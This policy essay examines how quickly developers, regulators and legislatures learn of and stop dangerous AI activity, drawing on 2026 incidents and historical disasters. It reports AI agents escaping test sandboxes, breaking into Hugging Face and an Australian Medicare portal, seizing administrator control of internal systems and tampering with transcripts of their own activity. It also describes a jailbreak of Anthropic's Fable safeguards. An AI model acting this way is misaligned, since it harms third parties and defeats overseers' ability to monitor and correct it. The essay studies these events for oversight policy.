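The quickest disclosure followed the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they found a way out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know who was responsible.

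OpenAI did not know of its own part in the attack at first either, and the dates in its technical report show that it nearly missed it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a security tool flagged agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They told Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The two companies had been investigating the same intruder. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July.

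Ten days from the first break-in to a public admission is fast. But staff at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to the test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, and advised that there was no need to stop it.
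- On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The lag was 56 days if counted from 26 May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says that a monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI is judging that system by an attack it already knows about, and the system might not detect a new kind of attack as quickly.

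The public also didn't get the full story on 21 July. Perez points out that the first account described a single system straying in pursuit of its goal, but the account that replaced it in August described about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 46 days after the first break-in. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside review the same day, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That left out the signals in May and June, which a government would need to study to learn how such behaviour begins.

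After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed what its models had done in earlier training and tests. In mid-August it discovered an older intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the company's own account and on reporting by the Guardian. On 18 June, one of OpenAI's agents was researching public spending on medicine and consulted a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked access to some of the information, and the agent got around the block and into non-public files. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

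The news then took almost two weeks to get through the government to the public. Staff at Services Australia read the email on 11 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says the call to the prime minister's office came the following weekend, nine or ten days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. Earlier that month, his deputy had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not mention the breach.

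Albanese ordered an investigation that would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). That failure was the main difference from the July attack, which the victim noticed first. Australian ministers told Information Age that the impact was relatively minor and the portal held no sensitive data (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Officials would presumably have passed on news of a serious breach faster, but most of the delay came before OpenAI itself knew about the intrusion.

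Two other companies took about as long to tell the public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during testing in May, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, and the news came out in September. The ranges in the table below allow for any day in those months.

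| Incident | First break-in | Developer found it | A government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | by 16 July, without knowing whose agents (5 days) | 21 July (10 days) |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare | 18 June | mid-August (about 58 days) | 10 September (84 days) | 23 September (97 days) |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | April | not established | not established | 30 July (91–120 days) |
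| Gemini and three companies | May | not established | not established | September (93–152 days) |

In three of the four cases, the public learned of the break-in three months or more after it happened. Everyone would notice a disaster at once. If a city lost its electricity, the government would know within minutes, but it would still have to find out that AI was responsible and whose AI it was. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it could not identify the agent's owner until OpenAI got in touch.

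OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed there was no malicious intent, as The Record reports. But a company that expected a ban or a prosecution might investigate slowly. The company's records might also be unreliable, since Chan and colleagues report that the agents in the July attack tried to tamper with transcripts of their own activity.

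### How an acceleration could stay out of sight

AI research could accelerate without an AI system ever leaving the company's computers. An automated researcher changes some training code, runs an experiment and keeps the change if it helps. Nobody outside the company uses the system, loses data to it or sees it fail. Thousands of such improvements could follow one another with no change visible from outside the data centre.

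Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why regulators find it hard to see how companies use AI internally. Regulators learn about a released product from customers' complaints, independent researchers' tests, news coverage and competitors' studies, whatever the company chooses to disclose. But if a company uses a system only internally, regulators have to rely on what the company tells them.

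The systems that outsiders see least may also have the most freedom. Companies often give their own researchers versions that will comply with any request, and may let these systems change code or start training runs. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that only a few people at OpenAI used and that the company never intended to release. If it had stayed within OpenAI's network, the public might never have heard of it.

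The company may adopt such a system gradually, with no clear starting date. Researchers might try it on a few experiments, then give it routine work, and after some months find that they could not manage without it. Outsiders might eventually notice the company's products improving unusually fast, but only if it released the improvements.

A disaster might not reveal any of this. It might involve an older model that had already been released, while a much better one was doing research inside the company. The government would then know that it had to respond, but not how much time remained to stop an intelligence explosion.

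### What developers have to report

California and New York have set deadlines for AI developers to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

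The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must report, throughout a model's life, serious incidents such as serious cybersecurity breaches or disruption of critical infrastructure. Kwon and Casper note that this requirement applies even if the company never releases the model.

These deadlines would have made a modest difference in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had reported the intrusion within 15 days of finding it, the notice would have come around 30 August, 11 days before the actual email. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have come about 23 days before the email. But neither deadline would have shortened the roughly 58 days that passed before OpenAI found the intrusion.

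It is also unclear whether either state would count a break-in at a statistics portal as a critical safety incident. Even if California did, the report might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments.

An acceleration that goes as planned is not an incident. For internal use, both state laws rely mainly on confidential quarterly summaries, in which large developers must report their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models. Developers must also review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries need not include the underlying test results, and that neither law gives regulators an independent way to check the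 summaries.

An AI system can also change a lot in the three months between reports. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains a little every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March it could be far more capable, but the company might have judged every change too small to disclose. Near the end of Chan and colleagues' seventeen-month calculation, the software might become almost sixteen times as good between one quarterly summary and the next.

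New York will require large developers to register and to renew every two years, so its officials will know which companies to watch, but not which systems those companies run. California has no register but does more to help employees report concerns. Large developers there must give safety staff a way to report anonymously, and the law protects those staff from retaliation. An employee may be the regulator's best source of information about a system used only internally.

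European regulators have a similar difficulty. A company must give them a detailed report on a model's abilities when it places the model on the market. If it keeps the model to itself, they mainly receive a general description of its safety procedures.

A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further by letting the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model. But the department would first have to know which developers to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a system that breaks the rules applies only if the system is released outside the company. Kwon and Casper think a developer could run a highly capable system internally for years without the department finding out.

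Regulators in other dangerous industries depend less on what companies choose to report. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly place independent auditors inside some AI companies. They also want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and any incidents involving internal systems. A government with this information could see AI progress start to accelerate without waiting for something to go wrong.

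Officials who learn of an incident would still need the authority to act. Perez finds that American state laws on AI require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but do not give officials the power to stop a system that is already running.

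## How long legislatures have taken after disasters

If no official has the power to stop a dangerous activity, the decision lag lasts at least until a legislature creates that power. Past disasters give a rough idea of how long this takes. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns 27 days after a massacre. After New York declared an emergency at a toxic waste dump, the United States Congress took more than two years to set up a fund for cleaning up toxic waste. The number of victims explains little of the difference. The number of people who could delay a bill, and whether someone had already drafted one, seem to have mattered more.

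### From the disaster to the vote

The table below counts the days from eight disasters to a new law or to an important vote on one. Most of the American dates come from *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn 2007), which studied how members of the House of Representatives voted after five environmental disasters. A bill that passes the House still needs the Senate and the president, so the intervals that end with a House vote are minimums for the time to a new law.

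| Disaster | Clock starts | What the legislature did | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosque shootings, Christchurch | 15 March 2019 | Gun ban became law | 11 April 2019 | 27 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, Alaska | 24 March 1989 | House passed a bill on liability for spills | 9 November 1989 | at least 230 |
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, Pennsylvania | 28 March 1979 | House voted to make the nuclear regulator report which reactors met safety rules | 29 November 1979 | at least 246 |
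| Elixir sulfanilamide poisonings, United States | 11 October 1937 | Drug safety act became law | 25 June 1938 | 257 |
| Thalidomide birth defects, worldwide | 26 November 1961 | Stricter American drug rules became law | 10 October 1962 | 318 |
| Bhopal gas leak, India | 3 December 1984 | House voted to make American polluters report toxic emissions | 10 December 1985 | at least 372 |
| Love Canal toxic dump, New York | 2 August 1978 | House passed the "Superfund" clean-up bill | 3 December 1980 | at least 854 |
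| Chernobyl reactor accident, Soviet Union | 26 April 1986 | House rejected three proposals on nuclear liability and licensing | July and August 1987 | rejected |

Excluding Chernobyl, the median time is 257 days, or about eight and a half months, and the times range from 27 days to at least 854. Four of the seven times are minimums, so the true median is at least 257 days and probably a good deal higher.

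Some other well-known cases suggest how much higher. These are round figures from general knowledge, so they are less exact than the table:

- The PATRIOT Act, which widened the American government's surveillance powers, followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 in about six weeks.
- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts came eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt.
- Congress finished the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill.
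- The right-to-know act on toxic chemicals came about 22 months after Bhopal, and the Dodd-Frank Act on banking about 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed.
- The European Community took six years to adopt a directive on industrial accidents after a chemical plant released dioxin at Seveso in Italy.
- Nine and a half years separated Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test whose fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, from the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

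Together with the gun law, the two drug laws and Superfund, these make eleven cases, with a median delay of about 17 months. The two slowest were the only ones that required several countries to agree.

A law may also take effect later than it passes. New Zealand's gun ban came into force the day after royal assent, but the American drug law, *Public Law 87-781* (1962), applied only some of its changes at once. It postponed others, including new rules on antibiotics, until 1 May 1963. For up to two years, the government could not withdraw drugs that already had approval for lack of proof that they worked.

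### Choosing the first day

Unlike explosions and shootings, poisonings often have no clear date from which to measure a legislature's delay. Industry dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste at Love Canal in the 1940s and 1950s, and residents began to complain of illness in the 1970s. The delay in the table starts on the day in 1978 when the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. Starting from the first complaints would add years.

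The legislative response to thalidomide could plausibly be timed from at least four dates. Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the manufacturer of his suspicions on 15 November 1961, according to the encyclopedia article *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* (Samel, Albus and colleagues, 2019) gives 26 November as the date the drug left the West German market. The American heart specialist Helen Taussig heard about the birth defects from a student in January 1962, as *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* recounts, and went to Europe to investigate. Most Americans learned of them only in July, when Senator Estes Kefauver alerted the press.

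President Kennedy signed the new drug law on 10 October 1962. That was 329 days after Lenz's warning and 318 days after the German withdrawal, but only 71 to 101 days after the news broke in America in July.

The choice of start date changes individual cases more than the median. The table's median falls from 257 days to 246 if the count for thalidomide starts in July, and rises to 372 if the counts for the two drug laws start when Congress first took up the subject, in 1933 and 1959.

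July 1962 is probably the best starting point for the decision lag, since most members of Congress had no reason to act on thalidomide before then. The eight months between the German withdrawal and the American headlines belong to the disclosure lag. The 318 days in the table already include those months, so adding a separate disclosure lag would count them twice. For sudden disasters such as the Christchurch shootings, the two starting points are almost the same.

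### New Zealand's 27 days

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch and killed about 50 people. Six days later the government used an existing power to restrict some semi-automatic guns, and on 1 April it introduced a bill to ban them. The Firearms Safety Authority's *2019 firearms law changes* records that Parliament shortened the committee stage but still received more than 13,000 public submissions. Members voted for the bill by 119 to 1 on 10 April (1News, *Governor General signs Arms Amendment Act into law*, 2019). The *Arms (Prohibited Firearms, Magazines, and Parts) Amendment Act 2019* received royal assent the next day and came into force on 12 April, four weeks after the attacks.

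The bill spent only ten days in Parliament. New Zealand has a single legislative chamber, so no second house could amend or delay the bill, and almost nobody in the chamber wanted to. The police already administered the gun laws, so ministers did not have to create a new agency or decide which of several should be in charge. The police wrote the impact assessment and dated it the day the bill was introduced, according to the explanatory note to the *Arms (Prohibited Firearms, Magazines, and Parts) Amendment Bill* (2019).

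A semi-automatic rifle was also fairly easy for the drafters to define, because they could name its parts. Automated AI research is harder to separate from ordinary work at a software company, where people may use AI to write code all day. A legislature would probably need more than 17 days to draft a law that stopped the research and permitted the ordinary work, unless it was willing to stop a lot of other activity too.

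### A bill that waited five years

The American drug act of 1938 came 257 days after the disaster, which is the table's median, but the bill had been introduced long before the disaster happened.

By the early 1930s, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was out of date. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced it, recommended a complete revision in 1933. The first bill went to the Senate that year, beginning what the FDA calls "a five-year legislative battle". Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that Congress had settled most of the arguments by 1937 but was no longer making progress on a new law.

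In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for safety, and no law required it to test for safety.

The drug killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. Doctors in Oklahoma reported the first deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and the FDA heard three days later. The agency sent out almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who searched through sales slips and tracked down travelling salesmen. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Ballentine notes that the FDA had the legal authority to seize the drug only because the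 company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, instead of a "solution".

The public outcry revived the bill, and Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, according to the FDA. The bill had taken another eight months to become law, even though the draft was five years old and newspapers had reported more than 100 deaths.

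The elixir was long gone from the shops by then. The law helped later, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was too weak. Laws passed after a disaster often come too late to help its victims but in time to protect people from the next one. They would be less useful against an intelligence explosion if the first disaster came from an early stage of the explosion itself, because the delay in passing them would use up the time left to stop it.

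Thalidomide led to another law in much the same way. Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much and companies advertised them dishonestly. By the summer of 1962, he later claimed, his bill was losing momentum, and he used the thalidomide story to revive it. Reporters then discovered that the manufacturer had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors for trials. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), Kefauver reintroduced the bill with safety provisions that the agency had drafted, and both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October.

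This was quick for Congress, but Kefauver did not get the law he had set out to pass. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, notes that Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. A disaster can help a stalled bill pass, but probably not all of it. The provisions that survive tend to be those that the disaster has made hard to oppose, and legislators may drop the rest to pass the bill faster.

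Having a draft ready also mattered less than the New Zealand case might suggest. New Zealand introduced its bill 17 days after the shootings, yet finished sooner than Congress, which already had a text it had argued over for years. So few cases can't prove much, but the comparison fits the view that opponents with the power to block or slow a bill delay legislation more than drafting does.

### Two years to decide who pays

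The clean-up fund took much longer. New York declared an emergency at Love Canal in August 1978, and President Carter did the same within two weeks, so the federal government knew about the problem by then. The House voted on the final bill more than two years later.

The bill created a $1.6 billion fund, with 86% of the money to come from taxes on the oil and chemical industries. It also let the government sue companies for the cost of cleaning up what they had dumped. Both industries were wealthy and had good reason to resist these terms, and the result was a compromise. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group whose summary Kahn reproduces, called the bill a major accomplishment but regretted that it was weaker than an earlier Senate bill, which would also have compensated victims.

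The bill did not cover oil spills. Less than nine years later, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil, and the House had to return to the subject. Nearly all members wanted a law against oil spills, and the final vote was 375 to 5, but they disagreed about what the law should contain. They voted on six amendments in two days, most of them about whether states could impose tougher rules and when companies should lose their protection against unlimited claims. They approved one change to the liability rules by 213 to 207 and rejected a similarly worded one the next day by 185 to 197. The completed act came about nine months after the House vote because the Senate still had to agree.

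A law to halt AI research would raise similar disputes. Legislators might agree within days that something had to stop, then spend months deciding which companies to include, whether to exempt universities and who would compensate the owners of idle data centres. A crude emergency law could postpone some of these disputes. New Zealand's example shows that a legislature can do this when a disaster leaves almost nobody willing to defend what it wants to ban.

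### Disasters that changed no law

These lists cover disasters that were followed by a law, but many disasters lead to none. Leaving those out makes the expected delay look shorter than it is.

Disasters that don't lead to a law are easy to overlook. A table that begins with the elixir deaths, for example, leaves out earlier poisonings from other medicines that did not get the drug bill passed. After the elixir deaths, the head of the FDA reminded the public that the drug dinitrophenol had caused deaths and blindness for years and was still doing so. He also listed liver damage from cinchophen, a commonly prescribed drug, and poisonings from radium preparations. The bill had sat in Congress while these poisonings were happening.

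Matejova argues in *Silver Linings* that major oil spills expose the failure of existing institutions and force them to develop in unplanned ways. Kahn tested whether disasters shock politicians into supporting regulation. He compared fifteen House votes linked to Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez with the same members' votes on other environmental questions. On average, members were less likely to take the environmental side in the votes that followed a disaster. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to move towards regulation.

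Kahn's results do not show that disasters make politicians hostile to regulation, because campaigners may propose bolder measures after a disaster, which more members will oppose, and his data leave out some uncontroversial votes. For example, after Three Mile Island the House voted 350 to 10 to spend $5 million more on nuclear inspectors. His results do suggest that a disaster makes small measures easy to pass but does little to help large ones. He also found that newspaper coverage returned to its usual level within a couple of years, so campaigners who lose the first votes may get few more chances.

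*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019), by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, covers shootings and gun legislation in the 50 American states from 1990 to 2014. Poliquin counts more than 20,000 gun bills, of which nearly 3,200 became law. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found no significant effect of mass shootings on the number of laws that tightened restrictions. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws that loosened restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting.

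Mass shootings like the one that led New Zealand to pass a ban within a month usually led to no new restrictions in American states, and sometimes led states to loosen their gun laws. Legislators' existing views probably explain much of the difference. After a shooting, people who already thought guns were the problem wanted fewer of them, while people who thought guns were a protection wanted more. An AI disaster could divide legislators in a similar way.

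The table's median of 257 days leaves out disasters that never led to a law. Adding four of them would raise the median to at least 372 days. Adding eight would leave no finite median, since most of the disasters would then have an endless delay. Neither the 257-day median nor even the 17-month figure is therefore a good estimate of the time within which a legislature will probably act, because both describe only cases in which one did.

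### Conditions and halts

Even most of the laws that passed are only loosely comparable to a halt to AI research. The 1938 and 1962 acts let companies keep selling medicines that they could show were safe and, later, effective. Superfund made companies pay for pollution, and the oil-spill bill dealt with liability. After a leak in Bhopal killed over 2,000 people, the House voted by 212 to 211 for a measure that only required American companies to disclose their toxic emissions. New Zealand did impose a ban, but on privately owned objects that mattered little to its economy or defence.

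Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because governments considered it important to energy supply and national strength. After the Three Mile Island accident, the share of Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants fell from 57% to 46% within about two months, and the share opposed rose from 30% to 45%. In November 1979, Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, proposed a six-month moratorium on permits for new plants. It would have affected at most six to eight plants, none of them already under construction, and the nuclear regulator had already voluntarily stopped issuing permits while it studied the accident. The Carter administration still opposed the moratorium, and the House rejected it by 254 to 135. On the same day, the House passed a requirement to report on reactor safety.

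Kahn's fifteen votes follow the same pattern. The environmental side won seven of the eight votes on toxic waste, chemicals and oil, but only one of the seven on nuclear power. Four of the six nuclear defeats were on proposals to stop something, such as new permits, operating licences or a planned reactor. It is hard to tell whether members were protecting nuclear power in particular or would have voted against halting any large industry. Either explanation is a reason to doubt that a halt to AI research would come quickly.

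The nuclear test ban is the best precedent for restricting something that rival powers valued for military reasons. It also took the longest of these cases, and it still allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to test underground. One country could halt AI research on its own much sooner, but its legislators would have to accept that a rival might continue.

Still, a condition can have nearly the same effect as a halt if companies cannot meet it. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Other causes may have contributed, but critics at the time blamed the cost of proving that drugs worked. If a law allowed a company to automate its AI research only after proving that the resulting systems would stay under control, and nobody knew how to prove that, the company would have to stop. Legislators who would reject a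 moratorium might vote for such a law because it looks like an ordinary safety requirement.

Much would then depend on whether a company may proceed while the regulator is still deciding. Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market for more than a year by repeatedly asking for more data before the deadline. The 1962 law instead required companies to wait for the FDA's approval.

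## How fast governments can act under powers they already have

Officials who already have the legal power to stop an activity can act without waiting for a vote, which can cut the time needed for a decision from months to days. Within a week of the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors to close. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable AI models three days after their release. But German courts later ruled at least one of the reactor orders unlawful, and the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days and did not restrict most of the company's research.

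### Germany's reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant melted down. Four days later Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would close for three months while experts reviewed their safety. Her government relied on a clause in the Atomic Energy Act that lets regulators stop a plant if it endangers life, health or property. State governments, which supervise Germany's nuclear plants, issued the orders. On 18 March, a week after the earthquake, Hesse sent one to RWE, the energy company that ran the two reactors at Biblis.

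Nothing had changed at Biblis since the week before, and Hesse is not exposed to tsunamis. RWE obeyed the order but sued. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the order unlawful, because the ministry had not given RWE a hearing and had not shown the kind of danger that the clause required. The Federal Administrative Court let that ruling stand in December 2013. By then RWE's reactors had been off for well over two years, and they never ran again.

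By then a statute had replaced the moratorium. On 30 June 2011 the German parliament voted to close the seven reactors and an eighth permanently, and to close the remaining nine by the end of 2022. The law took effect on 6 August, 148 days after the accident. The three-month orders had run out in June, but the operators kept the reactors off until then.

Judging by the disasters in the previous section, 148 days is quick for a law. German politicians already knew most of the arguments, because Germany had first legislated to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima.

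The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out in 2016 but required compensation for some of the companies' losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. Another operator, E.ON, separately claimed about €380 million for the three-month moratorium. It lost in 2016, partly because it had obeyed the order without challenging it at the time. Because of that case, lawyers for an AI company would probably challenge a similar order in court immediately.

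### The drilling ban in the Gulf of Mexico

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil leaked from the well for almost three months. On 28 May, 38 days after the explosion, the US Interior Department suspended drilling for six months in water deeper than 500 feet. The order stopped work at 33 exploratory wells but did not affect wells already producing oil.

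Companies that supplied ships to the rigs sued on 7 June. Fifteen days later a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium. He accepted that the department could suspend dangerous drilling, but said it had not explained why the failure of one rig showed that all the others were dangerous. The department had also wrongly implied that a group of engineers had endorsed the moratorium, when they had reviewed only the department's other safety recommendations.

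On 12 July the department issued a new order with fuller reasons. It defined the banned rigs by their equipment instead of the depth of the water, but it covered mostly the same rigs. Companies had barely drilled in the 20 days between the two orders, because they expected the second. The department lifted the ban on 12 October, but approved no new deepwater well of the banned kind until the end of February 2011.

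Feldman's objection would be a problem for a government that wanted to halt AI research everywhere after an incident at one company. Officials would need evidence that other developers' systems were dangerous for the same reason, and those developers would hold most of that evidence.

Two other cases show how much the speed varies. The US aviation regulator let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after its first fatal crash, then grounded it three days after the second, in March 2019. The grounding lasted 20 months. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, about four months after accidents with dangerous microbes at government laboratories. The pause lasted until December 2017.

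### Two AI models withdrawn in an evening

Italy was the first Western country to use an existing power against a chatbot. On 20 March 2023 a software fault exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The authority acted under ordinary data protection law, and its complaint was about privacy, not the model's capabilities.

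The American order in 2026 was about what a model could do. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable was for the general public and had extra safeguards to block dangerous requests, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

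Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. After the government learned of the researchers' report, officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national security threat". Anthropic received a written directive at 5:21pm, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10pm. The models had been out for three days, so the decision lag was probably three days at most. The compliance lag, counted from the written directive, was under five hours.

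The directive barred foreign nationals, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff, from using the two models. It did not order Anthropic to withdraw anything from Americans, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers.

Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new frontier model releases. It accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls for a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit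 code.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the danger very differently. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's tests are more specific evidence than Sacks's account, but the company had an obvious interest in the result. Neither side claimed that anyone had used the jailbreak to cause harm. The government's speed is more impressive because it acted before a disaster, but acting on a risk alone also makes its decision easier to attack.

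The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos again to selected American organisations. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

### The legal basis

At first the public did not know which law the government had used. The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company confidentially that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

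The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep American goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that nobody had used either provision to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

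It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model, because the user never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

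The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign companies can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access looks more like transferring technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review finds this comparison weak, because the regulations do not count the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release of it.

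Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic was in no position to challenge the order but would plausibly have won if it had. A legally doubtful order can work for a few weeks if the company that receives it needs the government's goodwill.

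The threat of another order may work too. In late June, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Perez notes that the request rested only on voluntary agreements. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, later vowed to use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

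### What the directive did to research at Anthropic

The directive restricted who could use the two models, including within Anthropic. The company's foreign employees lost the right to use Mythos for two weeks, until the letter of 26 June exempted them. That letter did not mention Fable. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under these rules, so the ban mainly covered staff on temporary visas or in offices abroad.

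It did not forbid AI research. American staff could legally keep using both models to write code and run experiments, and Anthropic could have started training a successor that evening. Anthropic did not say in its two statements how many of its researchers lost access or whether their work slowed.

A similar but longer ban might have slowed research considerably, because many people who build frontier models are foreign nationals. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggests that applying the rule to every laboratory could make developing such models illegal. Rozenshtein adds that the rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

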